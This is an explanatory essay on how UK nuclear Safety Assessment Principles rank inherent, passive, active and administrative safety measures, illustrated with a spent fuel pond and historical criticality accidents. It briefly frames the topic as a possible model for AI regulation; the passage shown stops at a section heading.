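# How UK nuclear safety principles rank inherent, passive and active safety, and what AI regulation could take from them

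## How the UK nuclear regulator judges a safety case

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is the independent regulator of nuclear safety in Great Britain. It licenses the sites where operators run power reactors, make or reprocess nuclear fuel, store radioactive waste and maintain nuclear submarines. Each operator needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an installation is safe at a given stage of its life. ONR's inspectors judge safety cases using a published guide, the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs).

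The SAPs rank kinds of protection. Inspectors look first for a design that avoids the danger altogether, then for protection that works without power, controls or people, then for equipment that has to start up and act, and last for people following procedures. A regulator of artificial intelligence would face a related choice between a model that lacks a dangerous ability and one that has it behind a safeguard. How much of the nuclear ranking could carry over to AI depends partly on its legal force in the UK and on how inspectors use it.

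### The law behind the safety case

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate the kinds of nuclear installation it covers without a licence from ONR, and ONR can attach conditions to the licence in the interests of safety. It attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' legal commentary *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*. The most important here is Licence Condition 23(1), which requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for its operations and to identify the limits within which the plant must stay. Conditions 14 and 15 require the licensee to have proper arrangements for writing safety cases and for reviewing them periodically, in practice about every ten years.

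ONR judges whether a safety case is "adequate" by asking whether it meets the applicable law, mainly the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which covers every employer in the country, nuclear or not. The Act requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually shorten this to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which roughly means that an employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

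These duties mostly set goals and leave the means open, though there are some hard limits, such as the radiation dose a worker may receive in a year. No statute specifies how many pumps an operator must install, for example. The operator chooses a design and then has to justify it, which is why the safety case is so important in the British system. The law places the responsibility on the dutyholder, usually the company with the site licence, and the licensee cannot delegate it.

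Parliament established ONR under the Energy Act 2013. Before that, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate did the same job inside the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), so older editions of the SAPs carry HSE's name. ONR makes its own regulatory decisions but has a sponsoring ministry. In its annual report, ONR (2026) said sponsorship would pass from the work and pensions department to the energy department on 1 August 2026.

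### Guidance, mostly written with "should"

The latest final edition of the SAPs is ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which ONR lightly corrected in January 2020. ONR wrote it to help inspectors make consistent judgements, and warns designers that the SAPs are not enough on their own as a design standard. A replacement, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is still a draft.

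ONR explains that the draft uses "must" for its eight fundamental principles because they closely follow legal and international obligations. One is that protection must provide the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable. The other principles, including the ranking of protective measures, use "should" or similar wording. Departing from one of these does not in itself break the law. The inspector decides whether the safety case as a whole still shows what the law demands, and ONR tells inspectors to put an overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying each principle. Inspectors also choose which principles apply, since a fuel factory and a power reactor have different problems.

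Trimble (2008), in *Background to and experience using the NII's new safety assessment principles*, wrote that the SAPs are not design criteria, mandatory standards, or requirements that operators must meet unconditionally. Trimble was then a superintending inspector at the regulator.

An operator may therefore take a different approach if it can show an equivalent level of safety. HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2006) gives "the greater use of passive safe concepts" as an example of when this might happen, and adds that inspectors may need to examine such a case in greater depth. So an operator relying on passive protection could expect harder questions than usual, even though it was following the ranking. The matching passage of the 2026 draft omits the example.

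The technical assessment guides (TAGs) sit below the SAPs, and each helps inspectors apply the principles to one subject. ONR describes both the SAPs and the TAGs as non-prescriptive, but together they are the main written source of "relevant good practice", the inspectors' term for the established controls and standards they compare a proposal against.

### From hazard to evidence: a spent fuel pond

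Fuel removed from a reactor keeps producing heat because its radioactive material is still decaying. Operators store it under water in a deep pond, and pumps move the warm water through coolers. This pond can illustrate most of the terms used in a safety case.

ONR uses *hazard* to mean anything that can cause harm, and *risk* to mean the chance that the harm will happen. The fuel in the pond is a hazard. Adding a second pump lowers the risk but does not change the hazard, while moving the fuel elsewhere removes the hazard from the pond. If the possible harm is very great, or nobody can estimate its likelihood with much confidence, ONR may focus mostly on the hazard.

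A *fault* is a departure from normal running that could expose someone to radiation. Examples include a pump breaking down, an operator shutting the wrong valve, or an earthquake cracking a wall. Under ONR's *Glossary of terms* for the draft SAPs, such an unintended event is an accident if its actual or potential consequences are more than negligible for safety.

The *safety function* is what must be achieved whatever the fault. For the pond, it is removing heat from the fuel. A *safety measure* is anything that delivers that function or helps to. The pond's safety measures are its large volume of water, the pumps and coolers, and an operator who can top up the pond with a hose.

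A simple calculation shows how a measure becomes a claim. Suppose the pond holds 1,000 tonnes of water at 30°C and the fuel gives off one megawatt of heat. These are round figures, not those of a real pond. If all the pumps stop and the water keeps all the heat, it takes about 81 hours to reach boiling point, then boils away at about 38 tonnes a day. With 500 tonnes of water above the top of the fuel, no fuel is exposed until roughly sixteen days after the pumps stop.

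An operator might build on this with the *claim* that the fuel stays covered for at least a week with every pump stopped. The *argument* would be the heat calculation, plus the reasons why the gap between seven days and sixteen is wide enough to cover whatever the calculation leaves out, such as evaporation before the water boils. The *evidence* would be records of which fuel is in the pond, test results for the computer code that predicts its heat, and measurements of the water level. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide from June 2026, sets out this trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but lets operators choose their own layout and terms.

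The claim is also limited to stopped pumps. A cracked wall could empty the pond in far less than a week, however much heat the water can absorb, so the operator needs a separate claim about the strength of the wall, with different evidence. A safety case starts from a systematic list of faults because a sound calculation about one fault does little to show that the pond is safe from another.

Operators analyse the faults on the list in two complementary ways, which HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992) sets out clearly.

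In design basis analysis, the operator takes each fault that the design should withstand and shows that the protection would still work under pessimistic conditions, such as the worst permitted state of maintenance and one further failure in the safety equipment. In the 1992 version, the operator could leave out internal faults expected less than about once in 100,000 years. For the rest, it had to show that at least one barrier to the escape of radioactivity would stay intact and that nobody off the site would receive 100 millisieverts or more.

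In probabilistic safety analysis, the operator examines the full range of fault sequences, including those in which several things fail together. The operator estimates how often each sequence would happen and what its consequences would be, preferably using realistic rather than pessimistic numbers. Adding up the results gives an estimate of the total risk, and breaking down that total shows whether any one weakness contributes too much of it.

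An analyst doing the first kind of analysis on the pond would assume that one pump is away for repair and the other then fails. An analyst doing the second kind would estimate how often both pumps, the hose and the backup water supply are all out of action at once.

### How an inspector works through a case

A safety case for a large plant can contain many documents, and an inspector seldom reads all of it. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) describes how inspectors work. Before reading much of the submission, the inspector first works out what a good one should contain, including which standards apply and which topics it should cover. This helps the inspector catch omissions, which are often the most serious shortcomings. Someone who simply follows the operator's text tends to accept the operator's choice of scope without noticing it.

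The inspector then looks broadly across the top-level claims and spends most of the remaining effort where the safety significance is high, the design is new or the knowledge is uncertain. The inspector also samples a few less important areas. Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks one narrow matter and traces it down to the underlying evidence. In the pond example, the inspector could take the figure of one megawatt and ask for the calculation behind it, then the tests of the computer code, then the records of the fuel itself. Dallas thinks a weakness found this way, such as a figure that rests on somebody's recollection, is most unlikely to be the only one in the case. When time is short, inspectors should examine fewer samples in the same depth.

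The plant can also differ from what the safety case describes, so inspectors may visit the site to support an assessment. Three or four samples are generally enough for these inspections, and the inspector, rather than the operator, should normally choose them.

Sampling of this kind is good at exposing habits, such as careless referencing or asserting things without data. It is less likely to catch a single mistake, which may be in a part that nobody sampled. British regulators accept this weakness because the dutyholder, not the inspector, has to demonstrate safety. The operator's own committees and independent reviewers have normally approved the submission before ONR starts on it, so the inspector's review is an additional check.

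Inspectors judge whether a safety case is adequate mostly by comparing it with relevant good practice. This works well for familiar equipment, but Dallas notes that good practice is only a starting point where the circumstances differ from those in which it arose, as they usually do for a novel design. The inspector's judgement must be one that a reasonable person with the right qualifications and experience could have reached, and a court or a later inquiry may test it.

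For formal permission decisions, the inspector also rates the submission green, amber or red. Green means that it generally meets good practice, perhaps with minor shortfalls, and the inspector recommends consent. Amber means that it has significant shortfalls, and ONR considers withholding consent until the operator has dealt with them. Red means that it has major failures, and ONR withholds consent. If a red-rated case was meant to justify a plant that is already running, the guidance is to direct the operator under Licence Condition 31 to shut down the plant or process. The rating applies to the case as formally submitted and does not count improvements that ONR prompted afterwards.

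### The safety case guidance of June 2026

The *Safety cases* guide (TAG-001) replaced two older guides, TAG-050 and TAG-051. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* says that many safety cases had become documents produced mainly to satisfy the regulator, and that the aim is to return them to their original purpose as practical documents that operators use to run a plant safely. An independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce prompted the change with 47 recommendations in November 2025, which the UK government accepted in principle.

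ONR illustrates the worry about paperwork with an appendix on the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found serious failings in the aircraft's safety case. Full access to it was possible from only one computer terminal, and operators at the aircraft's home base did not know that the original existed. He also criticised poor safety cases more generally, because the people writing them set out to argue that a machine is safe when they should have been looking for reasons why it might not be.

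Most of TAG-001 concerns how to write, own and review a safety case, but it also reflects the preference for certain kinds of protection. ONR lists the use of inherent safety characteristics and passive safety measures "where possible" as one mark of a robust case. It treats a case as weak if it relies too much on administrative controls, or on arguments from probability, to make up for engineering that the operator has failed to support with evidence. An inspector who finds that a case relies heavily on procedures therefore has a reason to re-examine the engineering. Operators should also disclose where they have used artificial intelligence to write or analyse the case.

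### Editions of the SAPs since 1979

The inspectorate published its first set of principles, for power reactors, in 1979 and a companion set for nuclear chemical plants in 1983. It amended them in 1988 after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Frank Layfield, who conducted the inquiry, had noticed differences between the inspectorate's principles and the design criteria of the electricity board that wanted to build the plant, and recommended removing the avoidable ones.

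The 1992 edition merged the two sets and already contained both ideas at the centre of the later ranking. Under principle P61, the design concept should avoid hazards and keep conditions safe through inherent and, where appropriate, passive features, "without reliance on control or safety systems". In P62, HSE ranked the ways a plant might respond to a fault. The best outcome was no significant response, or a move towards a safer state. Passive features and engineered safeguards already working when the fault occurs ranked second, and safeguards that have to be brought into service ranked third. This was not quite the order inspectors use now, because it left out people following procedures and put passive features on the same level as some engineered systems.

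In 2006 the inspectorate rewrote the whole document, which grew from 47 pages to 139. According to Trimble, one reason for the new structure was that the 1992 edition had given some operators the impression that a safety case was mainly about meeting numerical risk targets, and the revisers wanted engineering and management to come first. The 2006 edition introduced the numbering still in use, with five key engineering principles from EKP.1 to EKP.5. EKP.1 covers inherent safety (KP.5 in the 2026 draft).

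The Fukushima accident of 2011 prompted the 2014 edition, although the chief inspector's report on the accident had found no significant gaps in the principles. The 2014 edition kept the 2006 numbering. ONR's January 2020 revision corrected small errors and updated references to regulations that had changed.

### Where the 2026 revision stands

ONR (2025) announced a full review of the SAPs in September 2025, with publication planned for summer 2026, but the timetable slipped. The consultation on the draft ran from 27 July to 18 September 2026. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December as the target for the final version, as did ONR's consultation page, but it had not appeared by early December. The 2014 edition, as corrected in 2020, therefore remains the latest final version.

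In its consultation document, ONR (2026) says it revised the principles to bring them into line with current law and international standards and to make them shorter and clearer. Staff used artificial intelligence in the drafting, under human oversight. They merged many specialised principles into broader ones and cut expectations tied to a single hazard or reactor type. They also put more emphasis on a graded approach, in which the depth of the safety demonstration grows with the risk.

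The draft's changes on low doses are the most likely to alter what inspectors do. Under the older editions, an inspector could stop pressing for improvements once a plant's estimated risks fell below the Basic Safety Objectives. The draft renames these objectives Regulatory Focus Levels and raises several of them. For a person off the site during normal operation, the level rises from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. For an employee who does not work directly with radiation, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Inspectors would therefore stop pressing for improvements at doses five times higher than before. ONR defends the new levels as proportionate, given existing legal limits and how accurately anyone can measure such small doses.

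These numbers may change again. ONR intends to update the risk framework once a government expert panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and it is open to another revision of the SAPs after this one.

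## Inherent safety and fault tolerance

The first key engineering principle, EKP.1 (KP.5 in the 2026 draft), sets the aim for any nuclear facility as "an inherently safe design, consistent with the operational purposes of the facility". ONR explains that an inherently safe design avoids radiological hazards rather than controlling them. It prevents a specific harm through an arrangement that makes the harm impossible.

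The words about operational purposes limit how far this can go. A power reactor exists to run a nuclear chain reaction, which fills its fuel with radioactive material. No power reactor design can avoid that hazard, so an inspector could not reasonably reject one for containing uranium. The inspector can still ask whether a hazard comes from the plant's purpose or only from the method the designer chose.

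ONR gives three ways to bring a design closer to inherent safety. The designer can cut the stock of harmful material to the minimum the plant needs, keep the material in a physical state that limits the harm it can do, and keep the energy in the process as low as its purpose allows. The plant should then rely less on its safety systems.

The amount of fissile material that is safe can depend heavily on its physical state. *Nuclear Criticality Safety Guide* (Pruvost and Paxton, 1996), an American reference work, describes 125 cans, each holding 10 kg of enriched uranium metal, that would not start a chain reaction even if they all ended up together on a concrete floor. For uranium-235 dissolved in nitric acid and surrounded by water, the guide's safe limit is 0.78 kg. Part of the reason is that the roomy cans keep the metal apart. A solution can also leak or overflow into unexpected places.

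ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) describes an inherently safe design as one that "eliminates hazards", whereas the 2014 wording described it as avoiding radiological hazards. The new wording sounds stricter but may change little in practice, because most of the recommended methods still reduce a hazard rather than eliminate it. The draft also makes it clearer that a design can be inherently safe either by eliminating the hazard or by leaving it in place and making the harm impossible.

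The draft adds chemical state to physical state, and a 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union shows why that might matter. A concrete tank there held radioactive waste containing nitrates and acetate, and a cooling system removed the heat of radioactive decay. After the system developed a fault, staff stopped the coolant because they mistakenly believed the waste no longer needed it. The waste dried into an explosive mixture and blew up, and 10,180 people had to leave their homes. The waste would still have been dangerous in a chemical form that could not explode, but stopping the coolant would not have caused that explosion.

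### Trevor Kletz and inherently safer design

Chemical engineers have a similar idea, which they usually trace to Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in process safety. According to *Inherent Safety* (Edwards, Foster and colleagues, 2015), Kletz had the idea after the 1974 accident at the Flixborough chemical works. He gave a lecture on it in 1977 titled "What you don't have, can't leak".

Ellis's *Making Facilities Safer by Design* lists principles based on HSE guidance. Designers should try to eliminate a hazard, then to substitute something less harmful, use less of it, use it in a milder form or under milder conditions, separate it from people, and simplify the plant. ONR's three methods cover the middle of this list. Separation is missing from EKP.1, although it can save many lives. On the Piper Alpha oil platform, where 167 people died in 1988, the living quarters stood on top of the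 production plant. Edwards and colleagues argue that most of the dead would have survived if the quarters had been on a separate platform connected by a bridge. A separate platform would not have counted as inherent safety under ONR's definition, because the oil and gas would have been just as flammable.

The chemical industry also tends to say "inherently *safer*", which compares designs. The HSE definition that Ellis quotes includes making a hazard less likely to occur. ONR's definition is absolute, because it requires the harm to be impossible. A plant that stores half as much of a toxic chemical as another plant is inherently safer in Kletz's sense, but it might be far from inherently safe in ONR's.

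The question about a plant's purpose also comes up in the chemical industry. The Bhopal plant in India, which released toxic gas in 1984, kept a large stock of an intermediate, a substance made in one step of a process and used up in a later one. Ellis explains that companies around the world justified tanks like this one by arguing that protective systems made a release sufficiently unlikely. Several of those systems failed at Bhopal. Union Carbide, the operating company, then decided to reduce and eliminate this kind of storage at all its similar plants, so the stock had apparently been more a convenience than a necessity. Oil and gas producers have less scope to reduce their stocks because, as Edwards and colleagues point out, the hazard is the product itself.

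Both papers recommend looking for such changes early in the design process. Once the main equipment has been chosen, removing a hazard becomes expensive, and designers usually add another protective system instead. An inspector who first sees a design when it is nearly finished may therefore have missed the best opportunities to remove hazards.

### Inherent safety is a higher standard than passive safety

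ONR warns in both editions that inherent safety is not the same as passive safety. In the 2014 glossary, passive safety means providing a safety function without an external input such as power, mechanical movement or an operator. Inherent safety is "a higher standard" because the dutyholder must demonstrate that the harm is physically impossible.

A concrete wall around a radioactive source is passive because it blocks radiation without anyone switching it on. But the source is still there, and the wall could crack or a worker could take out a removable block. Taking away the source would be inherently safe, at least for that room. "Passive" describes how a measure works, while "inherent" describes what can still go wrong, so an operator who shows that a design needs no pumps has shown only that it is passive.

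### The criticality-safe vessel

ONR's 2014 example of inherent safety is a "criticality safe vessel". Plants that make or reprocess nuclear fuel often handle uranium or plutonium dissolved in acid. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. If on average exactly one of them splits another nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself and the solution is *critical*. The reaction dies out if the average is below one and grows if it is above one, and the burst of radiation from a growing reaction can kill people nearby.

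Neutrons that do not cause another fission are lost, either because something absorbs them or because they escape from the solution. Engineers express the balance as a ratio, the effective multiplication factor:

k = neutrons produced by fission ÷ (neutrons absorbed + neutrons that escape)

The solution is critical when k is 1 and safe when k is below 1. The absorbed neutrons include those that cause the next fissions.

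The shape of the vessel affects how many neutrons escape. Fission produces neutrons throughout the volume of the solution, but they can leave only through its surface. In a long cylinder, the side wall's area per unit of volume is 4 divided by the diameter, so halving the diameter doubles it. Below a certain diameter, so many neutrons escape that k stays under 1 however tall the column is.

Pruvost and Paxton give this diameter as 14.4 cm for uranium-235 in nitrate solution, 13.7 cm for uranium-235 in fluoride solution and 15.4 cm for plutonium nitrate. These figures hold at any concentration, provided the solution is uniform. They assume that a thick layer of water surrounds the vessel and reflects some escaping neutrons back into it, so they cover a flooded room and most ordinary surroundings. In early American experiments, a bare aluminium cylinder of uranium solution had to be about 22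 cm wide before it could go critical, compared with about 14 cm under water.

The assumption about water does not cover close-fitting layers of thick concrete, lead, graphite or beryllium, which Pruvost and Paxton exclude from these limits. The figures also apply only to a single vessel, because two vessels near each other exchange neutrons. The built-in margin is small, at 0.02 in k, or roughly 6% of the critical mass for highly enriched uranium, so the American standard behind the figures requires operators to add their own margins.

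Inherent safety makes a harm physically impossible only as long as its assumptions hold. At a fuel plant in Novosibirsk, Russia, two flat tanks were supposed to be 10 cm thick, which should have kept them safe. The regulator had approved them for uranium enriched to 36%, but the plant had switched to 90% years earlier without consulting the regulator. Uranium gradually settled in the tanks as a crust and a slurry, and the walls bulged until they were as much as 13.2 cm apart. On 15 May 1997 the tanks went critical, and they did so five more times by the following afternoon. Nobody received a significant dose of radiation. The tanks were still passive, since they had no moving parts and needed no power, but they were no longer inherently safe.

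This may explain why, in the 2014 SAPs, ONR uses a vessel of this kind to illustrate inherent safety in EKP.1 but calls geometry the principal means of *passive* control in ECR.1, the principle on preventing accidental chain reactions. The vessel is inherently safe if it stays safe with every solution and in all the surroundings that the plant could produce, but passive if it stays safe only while somebody limits the enrichment and measures the walls. The 2026 draft drops the example from its principle on inherent safety.

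### What was safe at Tokaimura?

On 30 September 1999, three workers at the JCO fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing uranium solution for an experimental reactor. The uranium contained 18.8% uranium-235, far more than ordinary power-station fuel. According to Modern Power Systems' *Disaster in Tokai Mura*, the process was meant to use two "intrinsically safe" vessels, whose geometry made criticality impossible. But this process was slow, and under a changed procedure, workers mixed the uranium in steel containers instead.

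The three workers then took a shortcut of their own. They should have put the solution into a tall, narrow buffer tank, but its tap was only about 10 cm above the floor, so filling bottles from it was awkward. They instead used a nearby precipitation tank, which was easier to use and had a stirrer, but was 45 cm wide, about three times Pruvost and Paxton's safe diameter. The limit for one batch was 2.4 kg of uranium, and the workers poured in seven batches over two days. NSTA, the American science teachers' association, puts the total at about 16 kg. During the seventh batch, they saw a blue flash as a chain reaction began. It continued for about twenty hours, and two of the workers later died from the radiation.

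The accident could happen only because the operation combined a large quantity of uranium with a wide tank. One batch contained about 0.45 kg of uranium-235, which is below the 0.78 kg limit for a solution, so a single batch would have been safe even in the wide tank. All seven batches together contained about 3.1 kg, but they would have been safe in the narrow vessel.

Safety also depended on what was around the tank. A jacket of cooling water surrounded its lower half and reflected neutrons back into the solution. Emergency teams stopped the reaction by draining the jacket, then added boric acid, which absorbs neutrons, to make sure it could not restart. The solution and tank had not changed, but without the water they were no longer critical.

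The narrow, criticality-safe vessels never failed, which supports the physics behind them. But EKP.1 is about the design of a facility, and this facility had a wide tank within reach of people carrying uranium solution. Only a procedure kept the solution out of the tank. The *operation* would have been inherently safe only if every vessel that could receive the solution had been safe when full. The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adopted a rule of this kind after a criticality accident in 1958. It allowed only vessels with a safe shape in the areas where it handled enriched uranium solutions.

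If a plant needs a large vessel, the operator can put fixed neutron absorbers inside it, such as pieces of glass or steel containing boron. ONR accepts this as an additional measure, but the operator must then ensure that the absorbers stay in place and remain effective.

For criticality, ONR also expects a "double contingency" approach, in which the safety case shows that a chain reaction cannot occur unless at least two unlikely and independent changes happen at the same time. At Tokaimura, the workers had to exceed the batch limit and also use the wrong tank, but these changes were not independent. The same people made both during the same job, and both came from one easier way of working. Pruvost and Paxton had advised plants to make proper operations convenient and improper ones inconvenient, but the low tap made the proper operation the less convenient one.

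JCO was licensed on the basis that a criticality accident was not credible, and the company had not prepared for one. This confidence made the consequences worse when an accident happened, because experts and neutron detectors had to come from other nuclear sites nearby.

Even so, the wider record suggests that safe geometry helps. Criticality accidents in processing plants happened about once a year in both the Soviet Union and the United States around 1960, and about once a decade after the mid-1960s. By 1968, Soviet plants had replaced more than 95% of their unsafe vessels with ones of safe shape. Other things improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the vessels contributed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), no criticality accident had been reported anywhere since 1999, the year of the Tokaimura accident.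 The society credits more robust design along with better standards, hazard assessment, oversight and operating discipline.

### Moving a hazard somewhere else

A designer can make one part of a plant inherently safe by moving the hazard to another part, sometimes unintentionally. At the Recuplex plutonium plant in Hanford, Washington, in April 1962, concentrated solution apparently overflowed from a tank with a safe shape. A temporary pipe used for a clean-up then sucked it into a vessel 45.7 cm wide. Pruvost and Paxton report that the vessel ended up with about 1.4 to 1.5 kg of plutonium, around three times the safe limit for a solution. The resulting chain reaction continued intermittently for 37 hours, and the most exposed worker received 110 rem (1.1 sieverts). A safety case covering only the first tank would have missed this accident, even if everything it said about that tank was correct.

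Designers can also move a hazard on purpose. A chemical plant that stops storing a toxic substance may need more frequent deliveries, which puts the substance on public roads. Ellis lists increased transport of hazardous substances as one reason for a special design review. Spent fuel moved out of a pond produces just as much heat in its new location. Moving it can still be right if the new store is better, but the operator cannot count the move as eliminating the hazard.

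How much the operator can claim therefore depends on what the safety case covers. Under principle ST.6 of the 2014 edition, a case for a site with several facilities should consider the whole site, including how the facilities affect one another. This makes it harder to make one facility safer at the expense of another. Under the draft, a case for one stage of a plant's life should also take account of later stages, so an operator should not make today's process safer by leaving behind waste that is more dangerous to deal with.

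### Fault tolerance as the fallback

Where a designer cannot achieve inherent safety, ONR expects the design to be *fault tolerant*. Under EKP.2 (KP.6 in the draft), a facility should be as insensitive to faults as possible. Any failure, disturbance or operating error should either move the plant towards a safer condition or produce no significant response. If it makes the plant less safe, important conditions, such as temperature, should change only slowly. The draft keeps this wording.

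Many reactors show the first response because their chain reaction weakens as the fuel gets hotter, so a fault that raises the power tends to limit itself.

Ellis gives an example that fits fault tolerance. If the temperature control fails in an ordinary heated vessel, the pressure could rise until the vessel bursts, so designers add a high-temperature cut-out and a relief system. The alternative is to make the vessel strong enough for the highest pressure the heating could produce, so that it will not burst if the control fails. Ellis calls this elimination, but the hot liquid and the pressure are still there, so in ONR's terms it looks more like fault tolerance. The stronger vessel also needs more steel, and the extra cost may not be worth it for large storage vessels.

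The spent fuel pond in the previous section is an example of a slow response, because its water takes 81 hours to reach boiling point after the pumps stop. With a tenth of the water, it would take about eight hours. Halving the amount of equally hot fuel would double either time, so keeping less hazardous material also gives the operator more time.

A plant can be partly fault tolerant. At a fuel reprocessing plant in Idaho in 1961, a bubble of air pushed about 40 litres of uranium solution out of a safe section and into a cylinder 61 cm wide, where it went critical. The designers had foreseen this and designed the plant so that the solution would drain back into a safe shape. As a result, there was probably only one burst of fission. Heavy shielding protected the staff, and the plant was running again within an hour, according to Pruvost and Paxton. The design still fell short of EKP.2 because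 the fault caused a chain reaction. The operators later fitted the cylinder with steel plates containing boron.

A slow response is useful only if somebody notices the change and knows what to do. At Novosibirsk the uranium built up over many years. In 1996, the year before the accident, staff found and removed a 5.5 kg deposit from a vessel upstream of the two flat tanks. They did not check the tanks themselves, because the safety limits did not require anyone to monitor them for uranium.

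## The order of passive, active and administrative measures

A plant that still contains a hazard needs safety measures, however slowly its faults develop. Under the fifth key engineering principle, EKP.5 (KP.7 in the 2026 draft), the operator should identify the measures that will deliver each safety function. The ranking is in paragraph 155 of the guidance beneath the principle, where ONR looks for safety characteristics "as near as possible to the top" of a list of five.

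The spent fuel pond can illustrate the whole list. The safety function is removing the heat of radioactive decay, and the ranks run from the most preferred to the least:

1. Passive measures, which do not rely on control systems, active safety systems or people. The pond's water absorbs heat whether or not anyone switches anything on. A closed loop of pipe without valves could also carry heat to a cooler on the roof, because warm water rises.
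2. Active equipment that starts automatically. A sensor detects that the pond is warming up, and a controller starts a standby pump.
3. Active equipment that somebody has to start. An alarm sounds, and an operator starts the pump from the control room.
4. Administrative measures, which consist of people following procedures. Staff check the water level on every shift and top up the pond with a hose when it drops below a mark.
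5. Mitigation measures, such as filters. If the fuel overheats anyway, filters in the ventilation system catch some of the radioactive material before it leaves the building.

Manually started equipment and administrative measures both depend on people, but administrative measures depend on them more. Once an operator has started a pump, the pump moves the water. With an administrative measure such as adding water by hose, people also have to notice the problem, judge how much water to add and keep adding it for as long as the fuel needs it.

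Mitigation fits awkwardly into the list because it describes when a measure acts, while the other four ranks describe how a measure works. A filter that works without a fan is passive, so it belongs at both the top and the bottom of the list. ONR probably ranked mitigation last to stop operators from relying on filters when they could have prevented the accident. The next paragraph of the SAPs says that mitigation is no substitute for preventing faults or protecting against them.

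### What the 2026 draft changes

In the draft, ONR makes the order a separate principle, KP.7, "Hierarchy of safety characteristics". Under it, operators should prefer measures with passive aspects to active measures, and active measures to administrative ones. The wording is still "should", so the change makes the order more prominent but gives it no more legal force.

The new list has only four ranks because ONR removed mitigation. Removing it solves the problem with the filter, although ONR does not discuss the change in its consultation document. According to the draft, measures that prevent, control or mitigate an accident can all be passive, active or manual to varying extents. ONR still prefers effective barriers early in the course of a fault, but it now covers this preference in a separate principle.

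The draft also treats passive safety as a matter of degree. ONR names four things that a passive measure might not need: a signal to start it, moving mechanical parts, a working fluid and external power. Fixed radiation shielding needs none of them. "Actively initiated passive safety measures" are at the other end of the range, because they need something active to start them but then run by themselves. ONR generally prefers measures with more of these passive aspects.

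The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar scale, used in *Valutazione della risposta di sistemi attivi e passivi* (Burgazzi, Davidovich and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Italian research agency ENEA. Category A covers static structures, such as the wall of the pond. Category B covers systems in which a fluid moves, such as the loop of pipe without valves. Category C adds moving mechanical parts that need no outside power, such as a check valve that water pressure pushes open. Category D covers systems that need an external signal to start, such as a loop with a valve that a battery-powered controller opens.

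Under the 2014 wording, a strict inspector could refuse to call the battery-started loop passive at all, because it relies on a control system. The draft accepts it as partly passive, which describes the system better but makes the ranking less clear. ONR does not explain how to weigh one missing aspect of passivity against another, for example when one design has a moving fluid but no valves and another has no moving fluid but needs a signal to start. Counting the missing aspects would treat a check valve and a diesel generator as equally serious dependencies.

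Designers also use the word "passive" loosely. *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), a report for the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), covers systems ranging from those with no moving components to those that start with an electronic signal and the opening of a valve. A definition that European electricity companies use even allows a passive system to draw energy from batteries. An inspector therefore needs to know what a system depends on, and can infer little of this from the label.

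### The reasoning behind the order

ONR gave no reason for the order in the 2014 SAPs. The UK acknowledged this when nine countries answered questions for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Survey on the Regulatory Practice to Assess Passive Safety Systems* (2019). Its reply added that people "obviously" perceive passive systems as generally more reliable, because they have no moving parts or need no support services. In the draft, ONR states the reliability claim directly. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

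1. A measure with fewer inputs and fewer moving parts has fewer ways to fail.
2. People, especially under time pressure, are less reliable than automatic equipment.
3. Measures higher in the order are therefore generally more reliable.
4. Operators should prefer the more reliable measure.

The word "generally" in the third step is ONR's own. The draft says that measures with many passive aspects are "in general" expected to be more reliable, and that automatic measures are "generally" expected to be more reliable than manual or administrative ones. Because these claims are only general, one unreliable passive system would not refute them, and nobody can work out how reliable a particular system is from its rank.

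Other regulators gave somewhat different reasons in the survey. Finland wants to make plants less dependent on power supplies. According to Hungary's guidance, passive systems are also simpler, which makes their safety analyses easier to prepare and review. The United States encourages passive systems without requiring them. Its regulator cited about 40 years of risk studies, which found that active safety systems rely heavily on supporting services, such as emergency power and cooling water, and on operators who diagnose the accident correctly. Passive systems could eliminate these dependencies.

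Korea reported that its rules do not favour passive systems, and the Slovak Republic sets the same requirements for passive and active systems. So a competent regulator can do without this order of preference, provided it still checks whether each system works.

### Fewer parts and fewer failures

The first step of the argument is easy to accept for static structures. A thick concrete wall works without signals or moving parts, and engineers have well-tested codes for designing one. WENRA left static barriers out of its report for this reason.

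Suppose an active cooling system needs a power supply, a sensor, a controller, a valve and a pump, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. The whole system then fails about five times in 1,000. A passive loop whose only moving part is a valve with the same failure rate fails once in 1,000, or about a fifth as often.

But the operator could install two active systems, each able to do the whole job. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 40,000 demands. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a flood could disable both, or the same technician could set both sensors wrongly. If 5% of failures had a shared cause of this kind, the pair would fail about once in 3,700 demands, roughly ten times as often as if they were independent but still less often than the single passive loop.

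This shows that having fewer parts is only one way to achieve reliability. It does not show that active systems are better, because the operator could also build two passive loops. The order ranks measures by kind, but the reliability of a safety function also depends on how many measures the plant has and what they share.

The argument also depends on the remaining ways to fail not becoming more likely when the designer removes the pump. For passive cooling systems, this assumption is often the weakest part of the argument.

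### Weak driving forces

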